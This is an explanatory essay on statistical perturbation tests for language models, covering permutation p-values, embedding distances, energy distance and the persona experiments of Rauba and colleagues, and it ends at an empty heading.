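# What the distances in language-model perturbation tests mean: linking changes in a prompt to changes in what the model says

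## What a perturbation test measures and what it is taken to show

A perturbation test is a way to find out how a language model's responses depend on its prompt, the text a user sends it. The tester makes a deliberate change to the prompt (the perturbation), collects many responses to the original and many to the changed version, and calculates how far apart the two collections are. A patient's name, for example, should not affect the treatment a model recommends, and auditors can use the test to check whether it does. They do not need access to the model's internals, which companies usually keep closed.

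In a simple example from *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) asked GPT-4 a healthcare question, then asked it again with "Act as a comedian" in front. Their procedure returned a distance of 0.32 and a p-value below 0.001. Playing a comedian may well have changed GPT-4's medical advice, but the two numbers support that conclusion only if several assumptions hold.

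### Why one response before and one after prove little

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because of this randomness, sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts.

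Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, repeated requests often produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling together, so other people's traffic can alter a response. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this randomness, an accident of the computing system, from the randomness that designers add on purpose.

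Some models do not let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can fail with an error if it sets the temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, describes sending R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero. Both final answers were correct and equal in value, but the derivations differed token by token.

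So a difference between one response before a perturbation and one response after it may have nothing to do with the perturbation. Suppose a model recommends surgery in 70 percent of its responses and radiation in the other 30, and the changed prompt leaves these odds unchanged. A response to the original prompt and a response to the changed one will still disagree 42 percent of the time. If the changed prompt moves the odds to 60 and 40, the rate rises only to 46 percent. Nobody can tell from a single pair of responses whether the odds moved. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) reject comparing two individual answers for this reason in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, a companion paper about the influence of individual words.

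What a tester would like to compare is the whole output distribution, meaning the probabilities with which a model gives each possible response to one fixed prompt. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The full distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens each. The tester therefore samples responses to each prompt and works from those samples.

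Samples of responses can differ by chance even if both prompts have the same output distribution. The tester takes this shared distribution as the null hypothesis and calculates a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p values*, issued by the American Statistical Association in 2016, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. In a perturbation test, the result is the distance and the statistical model is the null hypothesis. The tester pools all the responses, shuffles the labels "original" and "changed" many times, and counts how often the shuffled collections are at least as far apart as the real ones. A p-value below 0.001 means that fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a distance that large.

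*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar scheme for detecting when a company has changed a deployed model, and it treats a lower p-value as stronger evidence of change. That reading is correct, but a low p-value does not show that the change is large or important, because even a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value given enough responses.

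### Why people want a distance in meaning

An output distribution is a distribution over texts, and two texts can differ in wording but have the same meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two answers that make the same treatment recommendation: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Suppose the plain prompt produces the first wording nine times in ten, and the changed prompt produces the second nine times in ten. The null hypothesis is then false, and a test on the texts themselves will correctly reject it, even though a doctor reading both sets of responses would find no difference in the recommendation.

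The same thing happens on a smaller scale with "10 cents" and "$0.10", the example in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), an early work on measuring a model's uncertainty about what it generates, distinguishes texts that use the same symbols, share a grammatical form or have the same meaning. The two radiation sentences share only their meaning. Probabilities cannot capture this distinction. A model may divide its probability among several acceptable phrasings of a single answer, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that an uncertainty measure computed on tokens then rises just as it would if the answer itself were in doubt.

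To compare texts by meaning instead, one can check whether each logically implies the other, or have another language model judge whether they are equivalent. Rauba and colleagues use a third method, embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, that a separate model assigns to a text. Developers train such models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so the two radiation sentences should receive nearly the same list.

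To compare two embeddings, the tester treats each as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them, the cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. If each text had only two numbers, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at a right angle and score 0. The test compares the similarities among responses to the original prompt with the similarities between those responses and the responses to the changed prompt. For the comedian, the distance between these two sets of similarities was 0.32, which is neither an angle nor the share of responses that changed.

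Rauba and colleagues assume that their embeddings preserve meaning. Pairs of outputs that people judge equally similar should have embeddings the same distance apart, except for a rescaling that keeps the distances in order. On this basis they write that "Rejection implies a detectable shift in meaning". When the test does not reject, they conclude only that the chosen similarity function detected no shift.

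The statistics support less of that claim than it may seem. Suppose the tester compares responses by their number of characters instead of by their embeddings. The shuffling works as before, and the p-value is just as valid, because under the null hypothesis the two collections of responses are interchangeable in every respect, including length. A rejection would again show that the output distributions differ, but nobody would call that difference a shift in meaning. Describing a difference as a shift in meaning relies on the assumption about the embedding, and even a very small p-value is not evidence for that assumption.

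Psychologists met this difficulty long ago. Nobody can inspect a personality directly, so a personality test needs a separate argument that its scores relate to personality. Such an argument tries to establish the test's construct validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply this idea to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. They distinguish the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task and the claim based on the results. They advise testers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon".

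Their scheme applies easily to perturbation tests, though that is not their subject. The phenomenon is a change in what the responses mean, the task is to answer the two versions of the prompt, and the metric is the distance. A distance with good construct validity would grow when the recommended treatment changes and stay the same when only the wording does, as when "is suggested" becomes "we suggest". It also helps to decide in advance what counts as meaning. A comedian's jokes matter in a study of how patients react to a model's manner, but not in one concerned only with the treatment.

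### Four inferences from the number to the claim

Getting from "0.32, p below 0.001" to "playing a comedian changed the medical advice" takes four inferences:

1. The prompt's meaning changed by a known amount.
2. The output distribution changed.
3. The embedding distance reflects meaning, and not wording, length or format.
4. Someone can name the change.

Any one of them can fail while the other three hold, and the failures look nothing alike.

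The inference about what changed in the prompt seems the safest of these, since the tester made the edit, but it requires knowing how the meaning changed as well as the text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes every edit to a prompt as a compound treatment, a term borrowed from the study of cause and effect. A tester who wants to vary a patient's gender has to swap the pronouns or state the gender outright, and either edit also changes the text in other ways that a model may react to. Adding "Act as a comedian" makes the prompt longer, puts a command before the question, and leaves unclear whether the advice itself should become silly or only its delivery. Suppose a tester replaces "male" with "female", the advice shifts, the embeddings register the shift, and a reader describes it correctly. The inference about the prompt still fails if any harmless rewording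 of the same sentence would have shifted the advice just as far.

The p-value concerns only the change in the output distribution. Without a correctly calculated p-value, a tester can mistake chance for an effect. Suppose the tester collects five responses to each prompt, and four of the five mention statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) before the change but only one of the five does after it. The prompts differ in a known way, the embeddings track the advice accurately, and any reader could name the difference between the two sets of responses. Even so, if the model mentions statins half the time under both prompts, a gap at least that large, in either direction, occurs about one time in nine.

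An embedding captures what it was trained to capture, which may not be meaning. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) uses cosine similarities between embeddings built to capture style to measure how closely an edited text resembles a person's own writing, so sensitivity to wording is appropriate there. An embedding meant to capture meaning may also pick up style, layout or length. Suppose a tester adds "use bullet points" to a medical question, and the output distribution shifts from paragraphs to lists. If the advice stays the same, a large distance between the embeddings does not show a change in meaning. Embeddings can also miss a change in meaning, as when "take the tablet" and "do not take the tablet" receive nearly the same embedding.

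The distance is least helpful for identifying what changed. Rauba and colleagues sum up their method with two questions, whether the responses change when the prompt does and "If so, how?", but the distance measures how much they change. It would be 0.32 whether the comedian's advice had become more reckless or more cautious, as long as the similarities were the same. The researchers deliberately reduce each pair of embeddings to one similarity score because they want to know how far the responses move, not where any of them lies, so the result omits any information the embeddings held about the direction of the move.

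Someone therefore has to read the responses and describe the difference, and the description can be wrong even when the shift in meaning is real. A changed prompt might make half of the responses more cautious and the other half less so. A tester who happens to read only three of the more cautious ones will describe the change as "more cautious", and won't be able to detect the mistake from the distance or the p-value.

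## How the test turns responses into a distance

Rauba and colleagues' procedure, distribution-based perturbation analysis, condenses two collections of responses into one number, the effect size ω. It then obtains a p-value with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels. The permutation test is sound, but condensing the responses loses a good deal of information, including some that an auditor would want to keep.

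### From responses to ω

The tester draws k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one. A larger k makes the estimate steadier and a real difference easier to detect, but every response requires a call to the model. In the code for their companion paper on individual words, Rauba and colleagues set k to 40, which gives 80 responses in total. The tester then computes an embedding of each response. Most of the experiments use OpenAI's ada-002 model for this step.

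The tester builds two lists of cosine similarities from these embeddings. The within-prompt similarities, P0, compare the responses to the original prompt with one another. Forty responses form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The cross-prompt similarities, P1, compare each response to the original prompt with each response to the changed one, which makes 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs. P0 serves as a baseline because it shows how much the responses vary when the prompt stays the same. If the perturbation has no effect, P1 should have the same distribution as P0. The test does not use the similarities among the 40 responses to the changed prompt.

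The effect size ω is the distance between P0 and P1. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. The tester divides the similarity scale into bins and works out what share of each list falls into each bin. For a bin b, let M(b) be the average of the two shares P0(b) and P1(b). Then

ω = ½ Σ P0(b) log₂ [P0(b) / M(b)] + ½ Σ P1(b) log₂ [P1(b) / M(b)]

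where each sum runs over all the bins and an empty bin adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, ω is 0 if the shares match in every bin and 1 if the two lists have no bin in common. The grouping into bins matters. Two similarities calculated to many decimal places hardly ever coincide, so without some grouping or smoothing almost any two lists would be at a distance of 1.

Rauba and colleagues chose this measure because it is symmetric, has fixed limits and is sensitive to both the location and the shape of the distributions. However, it does not depend on how far apart the bins are. Suppose every similarity in P0 is about 0.95. Then ω is 1 whether every similarity in P1 is about 0.90 or about 0.10. So ω measures how distinguishable the two lists are, not how much less alike the responses have become.

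For the p-value, the tester shuffles the 80 labels B times, recalculates P0, P1 and ω after each shuffle, and counts how many shuffles give an ω at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be 0. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so reporting "p below 0.001" takes at least 1,000 shuffles. The companion paper's code, which runs 500 shuffles by default, leaves out the added 1s and can therefore return a p-value of 0.

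Shuffling requires no new responses or embeddings. The tester calculates the 80 × 80 table of similarities once, and each shuffle only changes which entries belong to P0 and which to P1. Calls to the model usually account for most of the cost, which is why Rauba and colleagues prefer shuffling to sampling fresh responses.

### Why the test shuffles responses and not similarities

The p-value relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the responses is equally probable. Under the null hypothesis, the 80 responses are independent draws from a single output distribution, so the labels "original" and "changed" carry no information about them. The real ω then has the same distribution as the values produced by shuffling the labels, and the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5 percent.

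Careless sampling can break this property. If a tester collects all the responses to the original prompt on Monday and all the responses to the changed one on Tuesday, and the company updates its model overnight, the two groups will differ even if the perturbation does nothing. Alternating between the two prompts avoids the problem.

Similarities are not exchangeable, because each response contributes to dozens of them. Suppose 79 of the 80 responses are identical, and the other, a response to the original prompt, is off-topic and has a low similarity to all of them. That response accounts for 39 of the 780 similarities in P0, or 5 percent, and 40 of the 1,600 in P1, or 2.5 percent. A tester who shuffled the 2,380 similarities would treat the 79 low scores as separate events. Fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would split them as unevenly as the real data, so one stray response would yield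 a p-value below 0.01. Shuffling the responses instead keeps all 79 low scores attached to the stray response. Whichever group that response lands in, ω is at least as large as in the real data, so p is 1.

An early version of the method had this flaw. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes permuting P0 and P1 themselves and assumes "exchangeability in the similarity space". The 2025 paper shuffles the responses instead and explains that the similarity scores are correlated. The appendix of the companion paper still includes a function that shuffles two one-dimensional arrays, so anyone who reuses the code should check what they pass to it. Statisticians have other ways to handle the dependence. For example, *A two-sample test based on averaged Wilcoxon rank sums over interpoint distances* (2024) uses sets of distances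 that are independent of one another.

### What a rejection supports

As with counting characters, a rejection shows only that the output distributions differ in a way that the chosen similarity scores pick up. To conclude that the responses differ in meaning, we must also assume that the embeddings preserve human judgements of similarity "up to monotone transform", which means that the scores rank pairs of responses in the same order as people would, even if the gaps between scores differ.

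Suppose people rate three pairs of responses 2, 5 and 9 out of ten for similarity. Embedding similarities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 would satisfy the assumption, and so would 0.10, 0.90 and 0.91, because both sets keep the pairs in the same order. The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits this weak assumption because it depends only on the share of pairs in each bin, which doesn't change when the scale and the bins are stretched together. ω would therefore be the same for the embeddings as for the human ratings. If the assumption held exactly, a rejection would show that people perceive the cross-prompt pairs differently from the within-prompt pairs.

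The assumption concerns responses that people judge "equally similar", but it does not specify in what respect. Someone may call a joke-filled answer and a sober one very different even though both recommend the same treatment. An embedding that reproduced this judgement perfectly would satisfy the assumption, and the test would still reject the null hypothesis when only the style had changed.

The test can miss a change in how often the model gives two answers, even when the embedding clearly separates them. Rauba and colleagues caution that a non-rejection holds only under the chosen similarity function, but this caveat wrongly attributes the test's limit to that function.

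### A change in the advice that leaves ω at zero

Suppose a model can recommend only surgery (answer A) or radiation (answer B). Two copies of the same answer have a similarity of 1, and A and B have a similarity of 0.8. The original prompt produces each answer half the time, and the changed prompt always produces A, which is a difference a patient would care about.

Two responses to the original prompt agree half the time, so half the values in P0 are 1 and the other half are 0.8. The response to the changed prompt is always A, and the response to the original prompt is A half the time, so half the values in P1 are also 1 and the other half are 0.8. The two distributions are identical, so ω is 0.

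If we swap the prompts, the original always produces A and the changed one produces each answer half the time. Every similarity in P0 is then 1, while P1 is still half 1 and half 0.8. The average M assigns three quarters to 1 and one quarter to 0.8, and ω is 0.31. The two cases differ only in which prompt is called "original", so ω is not symmetric in the prompts, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric in P0 and P1.

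The even split is an extreme case of a more general weakness. Let p be the probability of surgery under the original prompt and r the probability under the changed one. Two responses to the original prompt agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a cross-prompt pair agrees with probability pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). The difference is

(2p − 1)(p − r)

If responses to the original prompt split evenly, 2p − 1 is 0 and r has no effect on ω. Near an even split, r has only a small effect, so the test is weak. If a model goes from recommending surgery 60 percent of the time to 100 percent, its advice has changed for 40 patients in every 100, but the rate of agreement moves by only 8 percentage points.

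These results are for the full output distributions, and actual samples vary by chance. For the even split, ω shrinks towards 0 as the tester collects more responses. At a significance level of 0.05, the test still rejects in only about a fifth of repetitions, and larger samples do not raise that rate. A tester who counted the answers would find surgery in 20 of 40 responses before the change and in all 40 after it, and would need no further statistics to see the difference.

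Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński proved in 1996 that, under some mathematical conditions, two distributions are equal if and only if the distances within the first sample, within the second sample and between the two all have the same distribution. *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions* (Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch, 2025) states the theorem in this form, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) says it holds in general for discrete distributions. P0 and P1 supply only two of the three distributions. The missing one describes the similarities among responses to the changed prompt. In the surgery example, those similarities are all 1, which would reveal the change.

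A difference between P0 and P1 therefore shows that the prompts behave differently, but they may behave differently even when P0 and P1 match. A tester can include the third list by swapping the prompts and rerunning the test on the same responses, as long as the significance threshold allows for two tests.

### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Some older statistics use all three kinds of comparison. The energy distance adds up the average distances between and within the samples:

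E = 2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y)

Here X stands for the responses to the original prompt and Y for the responses to the changed one. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) explains that the name "energy distance" comes from physics, because the formula resembles the energy that arises between two systems beyond the internal energy of each.

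In the surgery example, we measure the distance between two responses as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The average distance is 0.1 between an original response and a changed one, 0.1 among the original responses, and 0 among the changed responses. The energy distance is twice the first average minus the other two, or 0.2 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, and it stays the same if the prompts are swapped.

With this choice of distance, the formula has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two responses is just the product u · v. Let m be the average of the scaled embeddings for the original prompt and m′ the average for the changed one. Because the responses are independent, the average of u · v over cross-prompt pairs is m · m′, and the averages within the two samples are m · m and m′ · m′. Then

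E = 2(1 − m · m′) − (1 − m · m) − (1 − m′ · m′) = m · m + m′ · m′ − 2 m · m′ = ‖m − m′‖²

The energy distance is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. In the example, m lies halfway between A and B and m′ lies at A, so the vector from m′ to m is half the vector from A to B. Its squared length is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.1, as before.

Comparing P0 with P1 misses the change because of how their averages are computed. The averages are m · m and m · m′, and their difference, m · (m − m′), depends only on the part of the shift that lies along the original average, m. When the model moves from an even split to always recommending surgery, the average embedding moves at a right angle to m, so the difference is 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also depends on the shapes of the two lists, so it can detect some shifts at a right angle to m, but not this one.

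The cosine version of the energy distance can also miss differences, because two quite different sets of responses can have the same average embedding. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the second expresses how strongly the response leans for or against surgery. The original prompt produces (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) equally often, which represent moderate advice for or against surgery. The changed prompt produces the neutral (1, 0) half the time, and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) a quarter of the time each. A reader would notice that the model now either stays neutral or takes a strong position. But both averages are (0.8, 0), so the cosine energy distance is 0.

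Using the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the same embeddings gives an energy distance of 0.23. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), so the cosine version is equivalent to raising the Euclidean distance to the power 2. *Non-parametric Structural Change Detection in Multivariate Systems* (2018) explains that an energy distance is zero only for identical distributions if this power is strictly between 0 and 2. The Euclidean version uses power 1 and meets this condition, but the cosine version can be zero even when the distributions differ. In practice, embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with only a few dozen responses the Euclidean version can lose much of this advantage.

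Maximum mean discrepancy is a closely related statistic that uses a similarity function, called a kernel, instead of a distance. Its square is the average similarity within X, plus the average within Y, minus twice the average between them. If the kernel is cosine similarity, the result is again ‖m − m′‖². *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) names the Gaussian and Laplace kernels among the kernels that can detect any difference between two distributions, as the Euclidean energy distance can. *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) investigates the link between distance-based and kernel-based tests.

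*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) runs an energy test on embedded responses from Google's small Gemma 2 model. In their companion paper, Rauba and colleagues replace the comparison of P0 and P1 with the energy distance, partly because they want a measure that can "capture different moments of the distribution". But the cosine form they adopt captures only one moment, the average of the scaled embeddings. They also report that cosine, L1 (the sum of the differences in each coordinate) and L2 (Euclidean) distances ranked words similarly by influence, so shifts in the average may account for most of the change in their data.

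### The persona experiments

Rauba and colleagues ran the main demonstration of the method on nine language models, most from 2023 and 2024, using eight roles. Four roles were medical: doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor. The other four were the comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and a child. The researchers expected the responses to stay stable under the medical roles and shift under the others. The table gives ω for four of the models, with the p-value wherever it was below 0.05.

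| Persona | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 (p < 0.01) |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.36 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.31 (p < 0.01) | 0.18 |
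| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.30 (p < 0.01) | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.19 | 0.14 |

As the researchers expected, none of the medical roles produced a significant shift in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The non-medical roles matched the expected pattern less consistently. Only two of the four produced a significant shift in GPT-4 and three in GPT-3.5, and the comedian, robot and child each produced a significant shift in only one of the two models. For GPT-4, the robot had the smallest ω of any role, including the medical ones. GPT-4 may have given the same advice in both cases, or the test may have missed a change, and ω can't show which. Even the roles with no detected effect have ω values around 0.2, because chance differences between samples keep ω above zero.

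Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models show no such relationship between role and shift and are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B does not fit that conclusion. It had significant results for three non-medical roles and no medical ones, so it matches the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5 does and better than GPT-4 does. Gemma 2 9B shows the reverse, with significant results for three medical roles and no others. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image descriptions, had no significant results. This could mean that they are robust to the medical roles, or equally that their responses vary too much for the test to detect a shift. Across all 72 combinations of model and role, chance alone would produce three or four p-values below 0.05.

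A failure to reject can be weak evidence that two sets of responses are similar. In a related experiment in the 2024 version, Rauba and colleagues kept the questions fixed and compared other models' responses with GPT-4's. For GPT-2, a 2019 model not trained to follow instructions, ω was 0.28 and the average p-value was 0.10, although a reader would have little trouble telling its medical advice from GPT-4's.

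The results also depend on the prompt's length. Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens. At 800 and 900 tokens no role had a significant effect, which they relate to long contexts tending to make responses more uniform. The results at 600 tokens are harder to explain. The nurse (0.37), the medical practitioner (0.45) and the medical supervisor (0.33) produced significant shifts, while the comedian (0.18) and the robot (0.19) did not. The practitioner's 0.45 is the largest value for any role at any length. At 700 tokens the medical roles were back below 0.21, and none was significant. A real effect of medical roles on meaning would be unlikely to appear at 600 tokens and vanish at 700, unless the text added to lengthen the prompt interacted with the role.

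The choice of distance measure matters even more. Rauba and colleagues reran the experiment with six measures. One they added was the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount one must move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

| Measure | Doctor | Comedian | Child | Roles with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy distance, cosine | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 8 of 8 |
| Energy distance, L1 | 1.97 | 9.11 | 11.29 | 8 of 8 |
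| Energy distance, L2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 8 of 8 |
| Euclidean distance | 31.95 | 54.99 | 57.03 | 3 of 8 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2.72 | 4.36 | 4.57 | 3 of 8 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2 of 8 |

The child, the comedian and the NeurIPS reviewer have the three largest values under every measure. The significance decisions differ, although the paper's summary calls them "consistent across measures". With each of the three energy distances, the test rejects the null hypothesis for every role, including the doctor. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it rejects only for the reviewer and the child, not for the comedian. The relative sizes of the values also differ. The child's value is fourteen times the doctor's under the cosine energy distance, but only about one and a half times under the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

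"Act as a doctor" may well lead a model to open with a different phrase or to sound more formal. If so, the output distributions do differ, and the energy distance's rejections for the medical roles are correct detections, not false alarms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would then match the researchers' expectation for these roles because it is too insensitive to detect small differences of any kind, so its agreement is not evidence that it distinguishes a change of meaning from a change of wording. Changing the embedding model can also make every medical role significant.

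Rauba and colleagues also ran the test with BLEU in place of embeddings. BLEU scores two texts by the word sequences they share and ignores meaning. The child and the comedian again had the largest values, 0.66 and 0.65. The test rejected the null hypothesis for three of the four non-medical roles and one of the four medical ones, so it matched the expected pattern for six of the eight roles. The researchers advise against BLEU because it works on tokens and reacts strongly to small changes, but here it matched the pattern for as many roles as the embeddings did on GPT-4.

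The expected pattern is only an assumption. Rauba and colleagues call it a "helpful proxy" and based it on what the roles suggest. No human rated the responses to see which roles had changed the advice. For example, GPT-4 acting as a child may have recommended the same treatment in simpler words, and GPT-4 acting as a nurse may have recommended something a doctor would not.

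## What embedding distance registers and what it misses

How well a distance reflects meaning depends on the embedding, and current embeddings capture meaning only partly. They separate texts on different topics well, but are much worse at separating texts that make different claims about the same topic. This limits their use in perturbation tests, because responses to the same prompt nearly always share a topic.

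### Why training favours topic over claim

Developers usually create embedding models by contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article. They then train the model on large batches of these pairs, adjusting it after each batch to move the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of texts from different pairs further apart. Because training aims to change these similarities, *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats the cosine similarities of matched and unmatched pairs as a straightforward way to judge whether it has worked.

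For a text a with partner b, a common version of the quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/t) / Σ exp(s(a, c)/t) ]

The sum runs over b and every unmatched text c in the batch, and t is a small constant such as 0.05. Suppose a and b have a similarity of 0.8, and the batch contains 1,000 texts on other topics, each with a similarity of 0.1 to a. The topic alone is enough to pick out b, so the loss is only 0.0008 and training has almost nothing left to correct. If the batch also contained a text that contradicted b and had the same similarity of 0.8 to a, the loss would be 0.69, and training would push that text away from a. Random batches rarely contain such texts. Developers can add them, but only for the kinds of contradiction they think of.

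Even an embedding that contains the claim can give it little weight. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, split an embedding into a part c for the property of interest and a part z for everything else, such as topic, style and length. The cosine similarity of two texts is then

s = (c · c′ + z · z′) / (√(‖c‖² + ‖z‖²) × √(‖c′‖² + ‖z′‖²))

Suppose c has length 1 and z has length 3 in both texts. If the texts make opposite claims but otherwise match, c · c′ is −1, z · z′ is 9, and the cosine similarity is 0.8. If they make the same claim but their wording differs enough to lower z · z′ to 6, c · c′ is 1 and the similarity is 0.7, so the paraphrase scores lower than the contradiction. Real embeddings do not divide this neatly, but whenever z is much longer than c, a high cosine similarity mostly reflects a shared topic.

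Responses to the same prompt are much closer together than responses to different prompts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected responses from 18 language models and measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity. Responses drawn at random across prompts and models were 0.895 apart on average. Responses from different models to the same prompt were 0.176 apart, and two responses from one model to the same prompt were 0.101 apart. A perturbation that adds a role or changes one detail about a patient doesn't change the topic, so the test has to detect its effect within this narrow range of distances, where the embedding has had the least training.

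### What people notice in pairs of responses

Qiu and colleagues also asked people how similar such responses are. They chose 90 pairs of answers to open-ended questions from Infinity-Chat, a dataset based on real conversations with chatbots. The pairs covered most of the range of embedding similarity. The researchers edited some answers to vary headers, bullet points and stock openings and closings while keeping the content. Three of the eight participants rated each pair from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). Participants rated overall similarity first. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form (layout, sentence construction and tone).

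The researchers then correlated these ratings with automatic measures. Their main embedding model was Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They used it to compute a single embedding of each whole response, as perturbation tests do. They also embedded each sentence separately, found its closest match in the other response, and combined the matches in both directions. The table gives rank correlations with 95 percent confidence intervals.

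| Measure | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.417 (0.220 to 0.586) | 0.140 (−0.073 to 0.340) |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.606 (0.462 to 0.722) | 0.263 (0.059 to 0.448) |
| BLEU | 0.538 (0.358 to 0.688) | 0.325 (0.104 to 0.514) |
| Mix of punctuation marks | 0.485 (0.314 to 0.624) | 0.309 (0.107 to 0.487) |
| Whether both use lists | 0.161 (−0.053 to 0.365) | 0.590 (0.458 to 0.708) |

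BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, correlated with judgements of meaning at least as well as the whole-response embedding did, and so did a comparison of punctuation. With 90 pairs the intervals overlap, so the order of the top four could easily change in another sample, but these results don't suggest that embedding a whole response captures its meaning better than counting shared word sequences. Sentence-level matching uses the same embedding model but had a higher correlation, probably because representing a long response as one list of numbers loses content.

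Part of the shortfall arises because the raters disagreed with one another about what counts as the same meaning. Their agreement on meaning was 0.329 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For form it was 0.606. Two people's ratings of meaning correlated at 0.445. By the standard formula for averaging raters, even a perfect measure would then correlate at only about 0.84 with the mean of three ratings, so the embedding achieved about half of what was attainable. Carelessness does not seem to explain the disagreement, since raters who saw a pair again with the responses in reverse order repeated their meaning score in 19 of 24 cases.

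One pair of responses answers a request to explain a linear graph in graph theory. The first correctly says that the graph's endpoints each have one connection. The second says that every point has exactly two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The first response is also much longer and adds properties, applications and related concepts. The embedding similarity was 0.852. The three raters gave the pair 4, 3 and 2 out of 5 for meaning, an average of 3, and all gave it 1 for form.

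The weak correlation between embedding similarity and form is partly helpful for perturbation tests. Across 500 pairs from the same dataset, embedding similarity had almost no relation to whether the responses matched in their use of headers (−0.020) or in length (0.075), and only a slight one to their use of lists (0.139). A prompt that turns paragraphs into bullet points may therefore produce a smaller distance than expected. Embedding similarity was more strongly correlated with similarity in wording, at 0.633 for BLEU and 0.535 for the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. But responses with the same content also tend to share words, so we can't tell from these correlations whether wording itself moves the embedding.

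People's overall judgements of similarity depended on both meaning and form. Meaning correlated with overall similarity at 0.714 when form was held constant, and form correlated with it at 0.326 when meaning was held constant. An embedding that responded only to meaning would therefore violate Rauba and colleagues' assumption as written.

### Numbers

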